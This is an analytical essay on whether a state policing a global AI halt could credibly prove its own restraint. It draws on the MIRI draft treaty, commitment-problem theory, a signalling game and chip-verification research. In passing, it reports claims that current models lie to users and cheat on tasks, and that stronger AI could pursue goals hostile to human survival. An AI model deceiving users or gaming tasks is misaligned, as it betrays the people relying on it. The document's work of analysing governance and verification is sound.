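# Whether a State That Enforces a Global AI Halt Can Prove Its Own Restraint

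## What would it mean for a state to police an AI halt and abstain itself?

An AI halt is a global ban on making AI systems more capable than an agreed limit. No such ban exists as of December 2026, but several researchers have proposed one. Someone would have to enforce it by finding and stopping forbidden AI development. The *enforcing power* is the state, or small group of states, that takes on this job. It tells everyone else to stop work on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, and promises to stop as well. Its *abstention* is its own compliance with the ban, in secret as well as in public. Its *rivals*, the states with the most reason to doubt its promise, are those that could develop frontier AI themselves and fear what the enforcing power would do with a lead.

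### Why some researchers want a halt

The case for a halt rests on fears about *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published one detailed version of this case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty and gives the reasons for each article.

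Scher and colleagues' worry starts with how developers make modern AI. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in conditions unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. They infer that a much stronger system could pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that the field is not on track to solve this problem, which researchers call *alignment*, before someone builds superintelligence.

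They do not try to prove that last claim in full. They rely on the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction is more than any government should accept, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In an earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) go further and treat loss of human control as the default result of building superintelligence soon.

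Many people think the danger is smaller, or that a halt would sacrifice too much. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt could last decades and would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. But a government could want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists or an unstable balance of power, and the problem of trusting the enforcing power would be the same.

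### Why a halt needs an enforcer

If only cautious developers halt, others will take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but policed nobody else, the next developer would reach the same frontier in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough estimates for reaching the frontier as it stood then, and how much longer superintelligence would take is unknown. Still, they explain why the proposal is global and includes ways to force compliance.

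The enforcer has two tasks. The first is *verification*, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. This matters because every participant will suspect the others of running secret projects. The second is stopping a state that openly breaks the rules or never accepted them, which inspection alone cannot do. The MIRI proposal starts with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then moves to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and finally allows states to disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

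How quickly the enforcer must act depends on *breakout time*, which is how long a state would need to build forbidden AI after deciding to leave or break the halt. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use under supervision, and admit that this may keep breakout time short. If states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state that wanted to break the halt might need a decade or more to rebuild.

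### Who could do the enforcing

In the starkest arrangement, one state polices everyone. It would use AI-enabled surveillance to find forbidden projects and military superiority to shut them down, with or without other governments' consent. *Enforcement AI* is AI that this state uses for surveillance, cyber operations or military superiority in order to police the halt.

One of the scenarios that Barnett and Scher compare, the "US National Project", resembles this arrangement. In it, the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it must turn its technical lead into a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad political order all as high.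 For a coordinated halt, they rate the first two low and the last one medium. They favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgement, but rivals would still have reason to fear a state that stops everyone else's AI development while continuing its own. A single state that polices a halt and claims to abstain has to persuade rivals that it is not doing this.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would instead lead the coalition together, through a council on which each has a veto, and each would keep gathering its own intelligence on the other. Their mutual suspicion is useful because it gives each enforcer a capable and motivated watcher. Third countries would be in a weaker position. Any sizeable training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so a laboratory in France or India would have to ask both. Its government would also have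 to trust that Washington and Beijing were not quietly excusing each other.

A wider coalition would share monitoring and decision-making among more states. Scher and colleagues hope that their pair of states will grow into such a coalition. They would attract members with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, sanction holdouts where necessary, and deny non-members the chips altogether. An enforcer that cheated would have to deceive more states, but decisions would be slower and more people would have access to sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of states that can change the rules small. Even in a broad coalition, a few members would probably control most of the satellites, spies and armed force, so the others would still need a way to tell whether those members were obeying the halt themselves.

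Barnett and Scher also describe a world with no appointed enforcer, in which countries slow one another's AI development by threatening to sabotage it. No country in that world has to promise to abstain. Barnett and Scher doubt this arrangement would be stable, because it works only while each side can monitor the other's projects and sabotage them.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft makes the idea of a halt more concrete by measuring training in *FLOP* and hardware in *H100-equivalents*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total indicates how much computing went into a model. An H100-equivalent, a standard unit for counting AI chips, is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

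| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Training a new model | Prohibition |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model, including any model older than the agreement | Prohibition |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of connected or co-located chips | Operation only in a monitored facility |

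The top limit is lower than the amount of compute companies had already used to train models by 2025. Scher and colleagues cite two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. Under their rules, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous system, and they describe all the figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

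The chip limit backs up the training limits, mainly by making large secret training runs impractical. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. But a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could still be used for smaller violations. The same sixteen chips could pass the 10^23 limit on retraining an existing model in about ten weeks, and the 10^22 reporting threshold in about a week. The legal duty would still apply, but the hardware rule would not prevent a breach. To stop developers from splitting a big cluster to avoid monitoring, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on the same job.

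Above the size limit, inspectors would rely on *chip-use verification*, which means checking what known AI chips are being used for. They would need to distinguish running an existing model, which the draft permits, from training a new one.

Limits on hardware would not work for long without limits on research, which Scher and colleagues themselves call the controversial part of the draft. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. By the estimate they use, the requirement falls threefold each year, so after three years of unhindered progress it would be 27 times smaller. Work that once took sixteen H100s would then fit on a single chip, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore prohibits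 research that advances toward superintelligence or weakens verification, and it allows monitored training runs to use only methods from an approved list.

Exceptions to the halt complicate any test of abstention. The coalition's technical staff could authorise work on self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP, unless a council member objected. A rival that discovered a very large American training run would have to find out what the run was for and whether the exemption was genuine before concluding that it was a violation.

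### Promises that are easy to confuse

A state that promises restraint under a halt may mean that it will not develop stronger AI, will not use AI to dominate others, or will not leave the halt later. Rivals would want all three, but a state could break any one of these promises while keeping the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Not developing stronger AI is abstention in the sense defined above. It concerns what happens in data centres and laboratories while the halt is in force, so it is at least partly open to inspection.

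The promise not to dominate concerns how a state uses its models. A state could use its existing models against its neighbours for spying, hacking or military planning without training new ones or crossing any FLOP limit. Conversely, a government with no wish to dominate anyone might secretly train a stronger model only because it feared that others were cheating. A rival that found the model could hardly be expected to trust that this was the motive.

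Today's inspections cannot show whether an enforcing state will keep its promise not to leave the agreement. It might comply perfectly for ten years, keep its chips and experts, and then withdraw with the best starting position in the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this temptation, writing that leaders may weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The halt is also supposed to end once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and governments can control misuse, so even a loyal participant has a reason to think about who will be ahead when it ends.

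Whether an enforcing power can prove its own restraint is mainly a question about abstention. Domination and withdrawal matter because they determine how much a secret breach would be worth and how much a rival stands to lose by being wrong. The rival wants a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. An enforcing power may also try a *costly signal*, a sacrifice meant to reveal or change intentions, such as closing a valuable data centre while foreign observers watch.

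### The policeman's own AI

The central difficulty is that policing a halt may require the capability the enforcing state says it has given up. If a hidden project trains a model well above the limit and uses it to cover its tracks and defend its networks, an enforcer that has kept to the limit faces an opponent with better tools. The enforcer then has a sincere reason to want stronger AI, but outsiders cannot tell that reason from a pretext.

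How serious this is depends heavily on hardware. Scher and colleagues would locate chips through means such as supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers, none of which needs a frontier model. These methods work because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. If the research restrictions fail and training needs less hardware each year, there will be far more places to search, and the case for using powerful AI to search them will get stronger. Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but warned that advances in AI could erode it.

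How much an enforcer needs an AI advantage also depends on who is enforcing. A single state acting without consent has to use espionage to learn what inspectors would otherwise see, and superior force to obtain what treaty members would have agreed to. An AI advantage would be especially useful for both. If the American and Chinese governments admitted each other's inspectors, they would need less of an advantage against each other, though perhaps not against a determined outsider.

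### Where politics stands

Governments are discussing AI, but not a halt. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of wider trade consultations.

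Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, as Stan (2026) explained in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

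The next exchange was due by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the American side expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

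Bessent said the Shenzhen summit produced an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. That limits how AI is used, but not how capable either country's systems may become. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week. At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

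The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have pushed for something stronger. Before the September summit, they called on both countries to pace AI development, but neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

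## Why would a rational rival doubt the enforcer's promise?

Even a rival that doesn't think the enforcing state's leaders are lying can doubt that they will observe the halt themselves, because they would gain by cheating and nobody is well placed to stop them. International relations scholars call this a *commitment problem*: two states could both do better under an agreement, but at least one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can make it comply.

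### Commitment problems between states

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an influential account of why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly.

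Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would benefit from a promise to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because whoever is killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

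An AI halt looks more like another of Fearon's cases, in which one state is about to become much stronger. That state would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, since the promise might prevent an attack while it is still weak. But once it is strong, its neighbour will have to accept larger demands, so it will make them. Fearon illustrates this with Russia before 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russian leaders might have wished to promise that they would never push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. He thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have had the opportunity to push further, whatever its leaders had originally wanted. He believes this problem probably made Berlin more willing to risk a war, though he does not claim that it alone caused the First World War.

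How much does power have to shift before promises fail? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the size and speed of the change are what matter. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect to win by fighting now. It can hand over some of that today, but the rest has to come later, and it cannot credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then take by force. In the simplest version of the model, where both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state prefers to fight if

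Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the other side's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If war destroys 20% of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. So the model gives no reason to expect a nuclear-armed rival to start a ruinous war over a suspicion. It would have cheaper ways to act on its doubts, such as turning away inspectors or starting a hidden AI project of its own.

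Decades earlier, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described the difficulty from the side of the party that wants to be believed. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend them money or sign a contract with them. A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither can make the promise binding. The enforcing state would have a similar problem, because the strength that lets it stop other states' projects would also make it hard for them to hold it to its own promises.

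Schelling also pointed out that nobody can reliably observe whether some promises have been kept, so the parties may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it isn't what they care about. The FLOP and chip limits in the MIRI draft are such a bargain, since inspectors count hardware as a proxy for the capability that rivals fear. Sometimes the only workable promise is a physical one. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

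### The Patell and Guest game

The policy researchers Liam Patell (GovAI) and Oliver Guest (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) apply this theory to advanced AI in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. They ask whether it could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use that advantage to threaten their survival. If it could not, an adversary might attack first.

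They set the problem up as a game between a leading state and a rival. The play goes like this:

1. Chance settles the leading state's type, which is either restrained or aggressive. The leading state knows its type. The rival knows only the odds.
2. The leading state sends a signal. In the basic version, this is a promise not to exploit its future advantage, with a penalty of size m if it breaks the promise.
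3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict or wait. A conflict costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If the rival has waited, the leading state gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

An aggressive state gains D by exploiting the advantage, and a restrained one gains nothing. Either would pay the penalty, and the rival would lose L, which is larger than c. (The letters D and L here replace the paper's own symbols.)

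| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival starts a conflict | −c | −c | −c |
| Rival waits, leading state exploits | −m | D − m | −L |
| Rival waits, leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game can be solved by working backward from the end. Suppose the gain from exploitation, D, is 100 and the penalty, m, is 60. An aggressive state that has its advantage will exploit it, because it still comes out 40 ahead. The rival can work this out in advance, so the promise gives it no protection against an aggressive state. With a penalty of 120, exploitation would leave even an aggressive state 20 worse off than holding back, so the rival can safely wait. The penalty therefore has to be at least as large as the gain (m ≥ D).

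When the penalty is large enough, restrained and aggressive states make the same promise and both keep it, so the rival never learns which type it faces and doesn't need to. Patell and Guest prove that in the basic game no signal can separate the two types, because an aggressive state would always rather imitate a restrained one than face a conflict. They find an exception, but its conditions are demanding. The aggressive state would have to prefer an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects others to overtake it, and the penalty would have to exceed D by at least the cost of that war.

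### Which costs can make a promise believable

A state can attach costs to a promise in several ways. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which is based on when the state incurs the costs and whether its later behaviour affects their size.

| Type of signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it money? | Possible example in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
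| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass the government if it cheated |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Writing off an expensive data centre |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying every year for an international inspectorate |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets the payment back | A deposit that it forfeits by cheating |

Sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless for this purpose, even though a large sacrifice looks like good evidence of sincerity. Suppose again that exploitation is worth 100 to an aggressive state, and that a preventive war would leave each side 50 worse off. A restrained state would pay up to 50 to persuade its rival not to attack. An aggressive state would pay up to 150, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to exploit its rival. It will therefore pay any price that a restrained state would,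 so the rival learns nothing from the payment. The payment also doesn't change the aggressive state's incentives afterwards, because exploitation is still worth 100 more than holding back. Instalments that fall due whatever the state does have the same defects.

The money that the enforcing power loses by a gesture such as closing a data centre in front of foreign observers should therefore not reassure anyone much. If the closure destroys chips that would take years to replace, the rival does learn something useful, because the enforcing power no longer has those chips. This would be equally informative if the chips had been cheap.

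The remaining options are penalties that depend on the state's conduct. Tying hands usually puts the state's reputation at risk, while a reducible cost risks something more tangible, such as assets in escrow. In the model, both work when the state stands to lose at least as much as it could gain. Patell and Guest add a more speculative approach, the *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes exploitation impossible or extremely difficult, so no penalty is necessary.

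### Why the penalty may not hold

It may be possible to design a penalty that is large enough today, but Patell and Guest identify two reasons it could fail by the time it is needed.

The *power shift* problem is that a decisive advantage can make the penalties for breaking a promise matter less. If advanced AI makes a country's economy grow enormously, a deposit that looks huge now may be trivial later. Diplomatic penalties could weaken too, because states normally punish one another through later dealings, and a state that dominates the rest may not care much whether they want to deal with it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

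The *type shift* problem is that the government making the promise may not be the government that has to keep it. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and people who stay in office can change their aims as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held the power that a decisive strategic advantage would give, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use that power.

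In the model, a rival that fears the enforcer will change from restrained to aggressive waits only if the probability of that change is no greater than c/L, the rival's loss from a preventive conflict divided by its loss from exploitation. If the rival would lose 50 from conflict and 500 from exploitation, it will tolerate a probability of at most 10%. A halt could last for decades, and a 2% chance each year that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one adds up to about 33% over twenty years.

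A penalty that exceeds what any future government could gain by breaking the promise would restrain an aggressive successor as well as an aggressive incumbent, so the rival would not need to worry about type shift. The problem arises when the penalty is only large enough to restrain the government that agreed to it. Type shift is therefore mostly a reason to want a larger penalty, or one that later governments cannot remove, while power shift is a reason to doubt that any penalty will stay large.

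### From using an advantage to building one in secret

Patell and Guest model how a state uses an advantage it has already gained. They mention refraining from developing superintelligence as a different way to reassure rivals, but leave it outside their scope. Under a halt, the question is whether the enforcing power is building the advantage at all. Applying their reasoning to secret development therefore extends it to a situation that differs in important ways.

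Abstention is harder to believe than the promise in the original game because a breach is harder to see. A country would almost certainly notice another state trampling it, but it might see no sign of a training run inside a guarded data centre. Timing, however, makes abstention easier to believe. In the original game, the leading state breaks its promise only once it has a decisive advantage, when other states may be too weak to collect the penalty. A secret project takes time, and if inspectors find it early, the enforcing state does not yet have that advantage, so other states may still be able to collect the penalty.

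Research on preventive war suggests that secrecy matters a great deal. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a Political Violence at a Glance summary of work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, describes their argument that a fully visible arms build-up should never lead to war through a commitment problem. If everyone can see the build-up before it is complete, the threat of a response deters the state from starting it. States that want to change the balance of power therefore have a reason to keep their investments hidden or ambiguous. The argument assumes that someone can threaten a response, which is less certain when the state building up also polices everyone else.

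### An inspection example

A small calculation shows how likely detection would have to be to deter a secret project. Suppose a finished secret lead is worth V to the enforcing power. With probability p, inspectors or foreign spies discover the project before it is finished, and the enforcing power gets no lead and suffers a penalty K. Abstaining is worth zero.

The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)V − pK. The enforcing power abstains only if this is zero or less, which means that

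p ≥ V / (V + K)

If the lead is worth 100 (V) and the penalty is 10 (K), the chance of detection has to be at least 100/110, or about 91%, to deter cheating. If K is 1, it has to be about 99%. Only the ratio of V to K matters, so a tenfold rise in the value of the lead has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the penalty. If there were no penalty beyond the loss of the project, cheating would be worth a try unless detection were certain.

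In a study of nuclear arms control, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the RAND Corporation strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered included the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. In the inspection example, shutting the project down only takes away V, so K is above zero only if the enforcing power expects something worse.

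The figures of 91% and 99% are less daunting than they look because p covers the whole life of the project. If a secret programme needs five years and each year brings an independent chance of discovery, a yearly chance of about 38% is enough to reach 91%, and about 60% is enough to reach 99%. Quick projects are much harder to deter, and so are projects hidden in a permanent blind spot. In a blind spot the yearly chances are not independent, since a method that misses the project in its first year will probably miss it in the fifth.

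The example also leaves out some things that would discourage cheating. Secret projects cost money and may fail. A project with an even chance of success has an expected prize of 50 instead of 100, which lowers the required chance of detection to 83% when K is 10. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence might put V lower still, or below zero. But the rival has to guess V and K, because they are the enforcing power's own estimates.

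### How policing the halt makes cheating more tempting

Every member of a halt has some temptation to cheat. The enforcing power's temptation is unusually strong because its position shifts each of the three quantities in the example in favor of cheating.

A secret lead is more valuable when everyone else has stopped. In an open race, other developers follow close behind, so a lead of a few months may not be worth much. Under an effective halt, rivals would have to restart from monitored chips and scattered research teams, so a cheater's lead could last for years. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that gradual improvements in AI would not usually give one state a decisive military advantage, because others would make similar improvements and keep up. The paper says gradual progress could give a decisive advantage to a state that developed superintelligence unimpeded,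 but it describes that scenario as unlikely. However, a halt that stops everyone except the enforcer would create that scenario.

The enforcing state's superiority lowers the penalty it would face for breaking the halt. A small state that broke it might lose its data centres to sabotage or its economy to sanctions. If that penalty, K, is 100, a detection rate of 50% is enough to deter the small state from seeking a lead worth 100. Other states would struggle to punish the enforcer this way, and the more easily it can overpower their projects, the less it has to fear from their response to its own. An inspection system that deters the other members could therefore be far too weak to deter the state that runs it, even if the inspectors treat everyone alike.

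Verification may also favor the enforcing power, because that power controls much of the evidence. It would know what its satellites and spies can and cannot detect, and it could choose what to share. It could also explain away suspicious activity, for example as secret work on enforcement AI. Patell and Guest note that verification has to establish both that the AI systems rivals know about are acceptable and that there are no others. Ruling out others might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware inside the United States, which is intrusive even for a country with nothing to hide.

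The table starts from a case where the enforcing power would only just abstain, then makes these changes one at a time. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | V | K | Actual chance of detection | Chance needed | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 95% | 91% | −4.5 |
| The halt doubles the value of a lead | 200 | 10 | 95% | 95.2% | +0.5 |
| Superiority cuts the penalty | 100 | 1 | 95% | 99% | +4.1 |
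| Control of evidence hides the project | 100 | 10 | 80% | 91% | +12 |
| All three together | 200 | 1 | 80% | 99.5% | +39.2 |

Any one of the changes is enough to make cheating worthwhile. How far they apply depends on who enforces the halt. Under the joint leadership in the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could easily lower both K and p, because the other would be watching and could retaliate. The calculation is much worse for a lone enforcer, and for third countries that have to rely on the pair.

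### Reputation and allies

Someone could object that this exaggerates how free a powerful state is to break its promise. An enforcing power would need other governments to admit inspectors, report chip sales and apply sanctions. If they caught it cheating, it could lose that help and its alliances, and the halt might collapse as others restarted their own programmes. Schelling thought that many agreements hold because each side expects later dealings to be worth more than what it could gain by cheating now. He suggested splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each party can test the other at little risk and build trust that neither wants to lose.

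Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make a state's assurances credible. They also argue that even a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have something to lose, because using that advantage to trample others would mean giving up the chance to prosper as a leader that others admire. They think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself.

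*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that states normally keep treaties because violators can expect worse trade and less military cooperation. A state with a decisive advantage would, by definition, be beyond the reach of such punishments. The author puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain such an advantage at more than half. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, given how hard it would be to protect a country against nuclear retaliation.

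The objection is stronger for secret development than in their game. An enforcing power caught halfway through a project still needs its trading partners and allies, so their anger can hurt it. But its reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. In the inspection example, lost trust is part of K, which the enforcing power suffers only with probability p. If control of the evidence makes discovery unlikely, even a very good reputation does little to make the promise credible. Allies may also be slow to punish a breach if they expect the secret lead to protect them as well.

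Whether reputation is enough depends largely on how much a secret lead is worth. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or find strengths elsewhere. If the lead is worth only 10, a reputational loss of 10 lowers the required chance of detection to 50%, which might be achievable through ordinary diplomacy and espionage. If the lead would let one state dominate the others permanently, the same reputational loss hardly changes that required chance. A rival that cannot rule out such a lead therefore has good reason to ask for more than a promise.

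## Can outsiders check the enforcer's chips and data centres?

A rival that wants more than a promise can ask to inspect the enforcing state's hardware. Inspectors would have to find any undeclared AI chips and show that nobody is using the declared ones for forbidden training.

### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors could search for secret data centres or follow chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to follow the chips. A data centre can be hard to recognise, and distributed training lets several small ones work on the same model. Chips come from very few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and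 only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters above the sixteen-chip limit, listing the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, because a state could otherwise write off good chips as scrap and keep them.

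Chips sold before the halt are a bigger problem, because nobody tracked them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although Epoch AI did not try to find small ones.

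Satellites can help find data centres, which are recognisable from above mostly by their cooling equipment. This equipment is less distinctive at smaller data centres.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
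| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden 0.1 MW site would also be hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary commercial buildings each use about as much power.

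All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger one would be hard to conceal. Their estimates rely on public research, so intelligence agencies may do better.

In a *challenge inspection*, inspectors can demand to see a suspected site. The work inside is fairly simple. They count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the register, and install cameras so that nobody can move the chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately, without new technology. But a challenge inspection is useful only if somebody already has an idea where to look.

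### What a hidden stock could do

A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. A state might hide chips before the agreement takes effect, or buy gaming processors and modify them, although the second method would be easier to detect. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, the hidden chips would be worth between roughly $310 million and $16 billion, which a great power could afford.

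An H100 can theoretically perform 989 trillion operations per second. If about 40% of that does useful work in training, each chip contributes roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The time needed for a training run is then

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
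| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |

Even the smallest chip stock in the researcher's range could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP over a long weekend. That alone would give the enforcing power little lead, because the limit is below the existing frontier. A run of 10^26 FLOP is more worrying, because it is a hundred times the limit and about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

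The bottom row of the table probably makes cheating look easier than it would be. Half a million chips would need about 500 MW, which is very hard to hide in one place. Splitting them among 500 sites of 1,000 chips would make each site much less conspicuous, but the chips would then have to exchange data over slower links. How much this would slow training depends on future technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes the worst case, in which widely separated sites will train large models almost as efficiently as a single site. A project also needs experiments besides one big run, though some useful research needs very few chips.

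Such short training runs are harder to detect. In the earlier inspection example, a 38% yearly chance of discovery added up to about 91% over five years. At the same yearly rate, the chance is about 32% over 290 days and less than 1% over six days. Inspectors cannot count on catching the training while it happens. They would have to find the chips beforehand, while the state was hiding them, supplying them with power and connecting them.

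Chips wear out, and if production monitoring works, a cheater cannot easily replace them. The MIRI researcher therefore expects the hidden stock to shrink, but knows of no good estimate of how quickly. The danger from hidden chips would probably be greatest in the first few years of a halt.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

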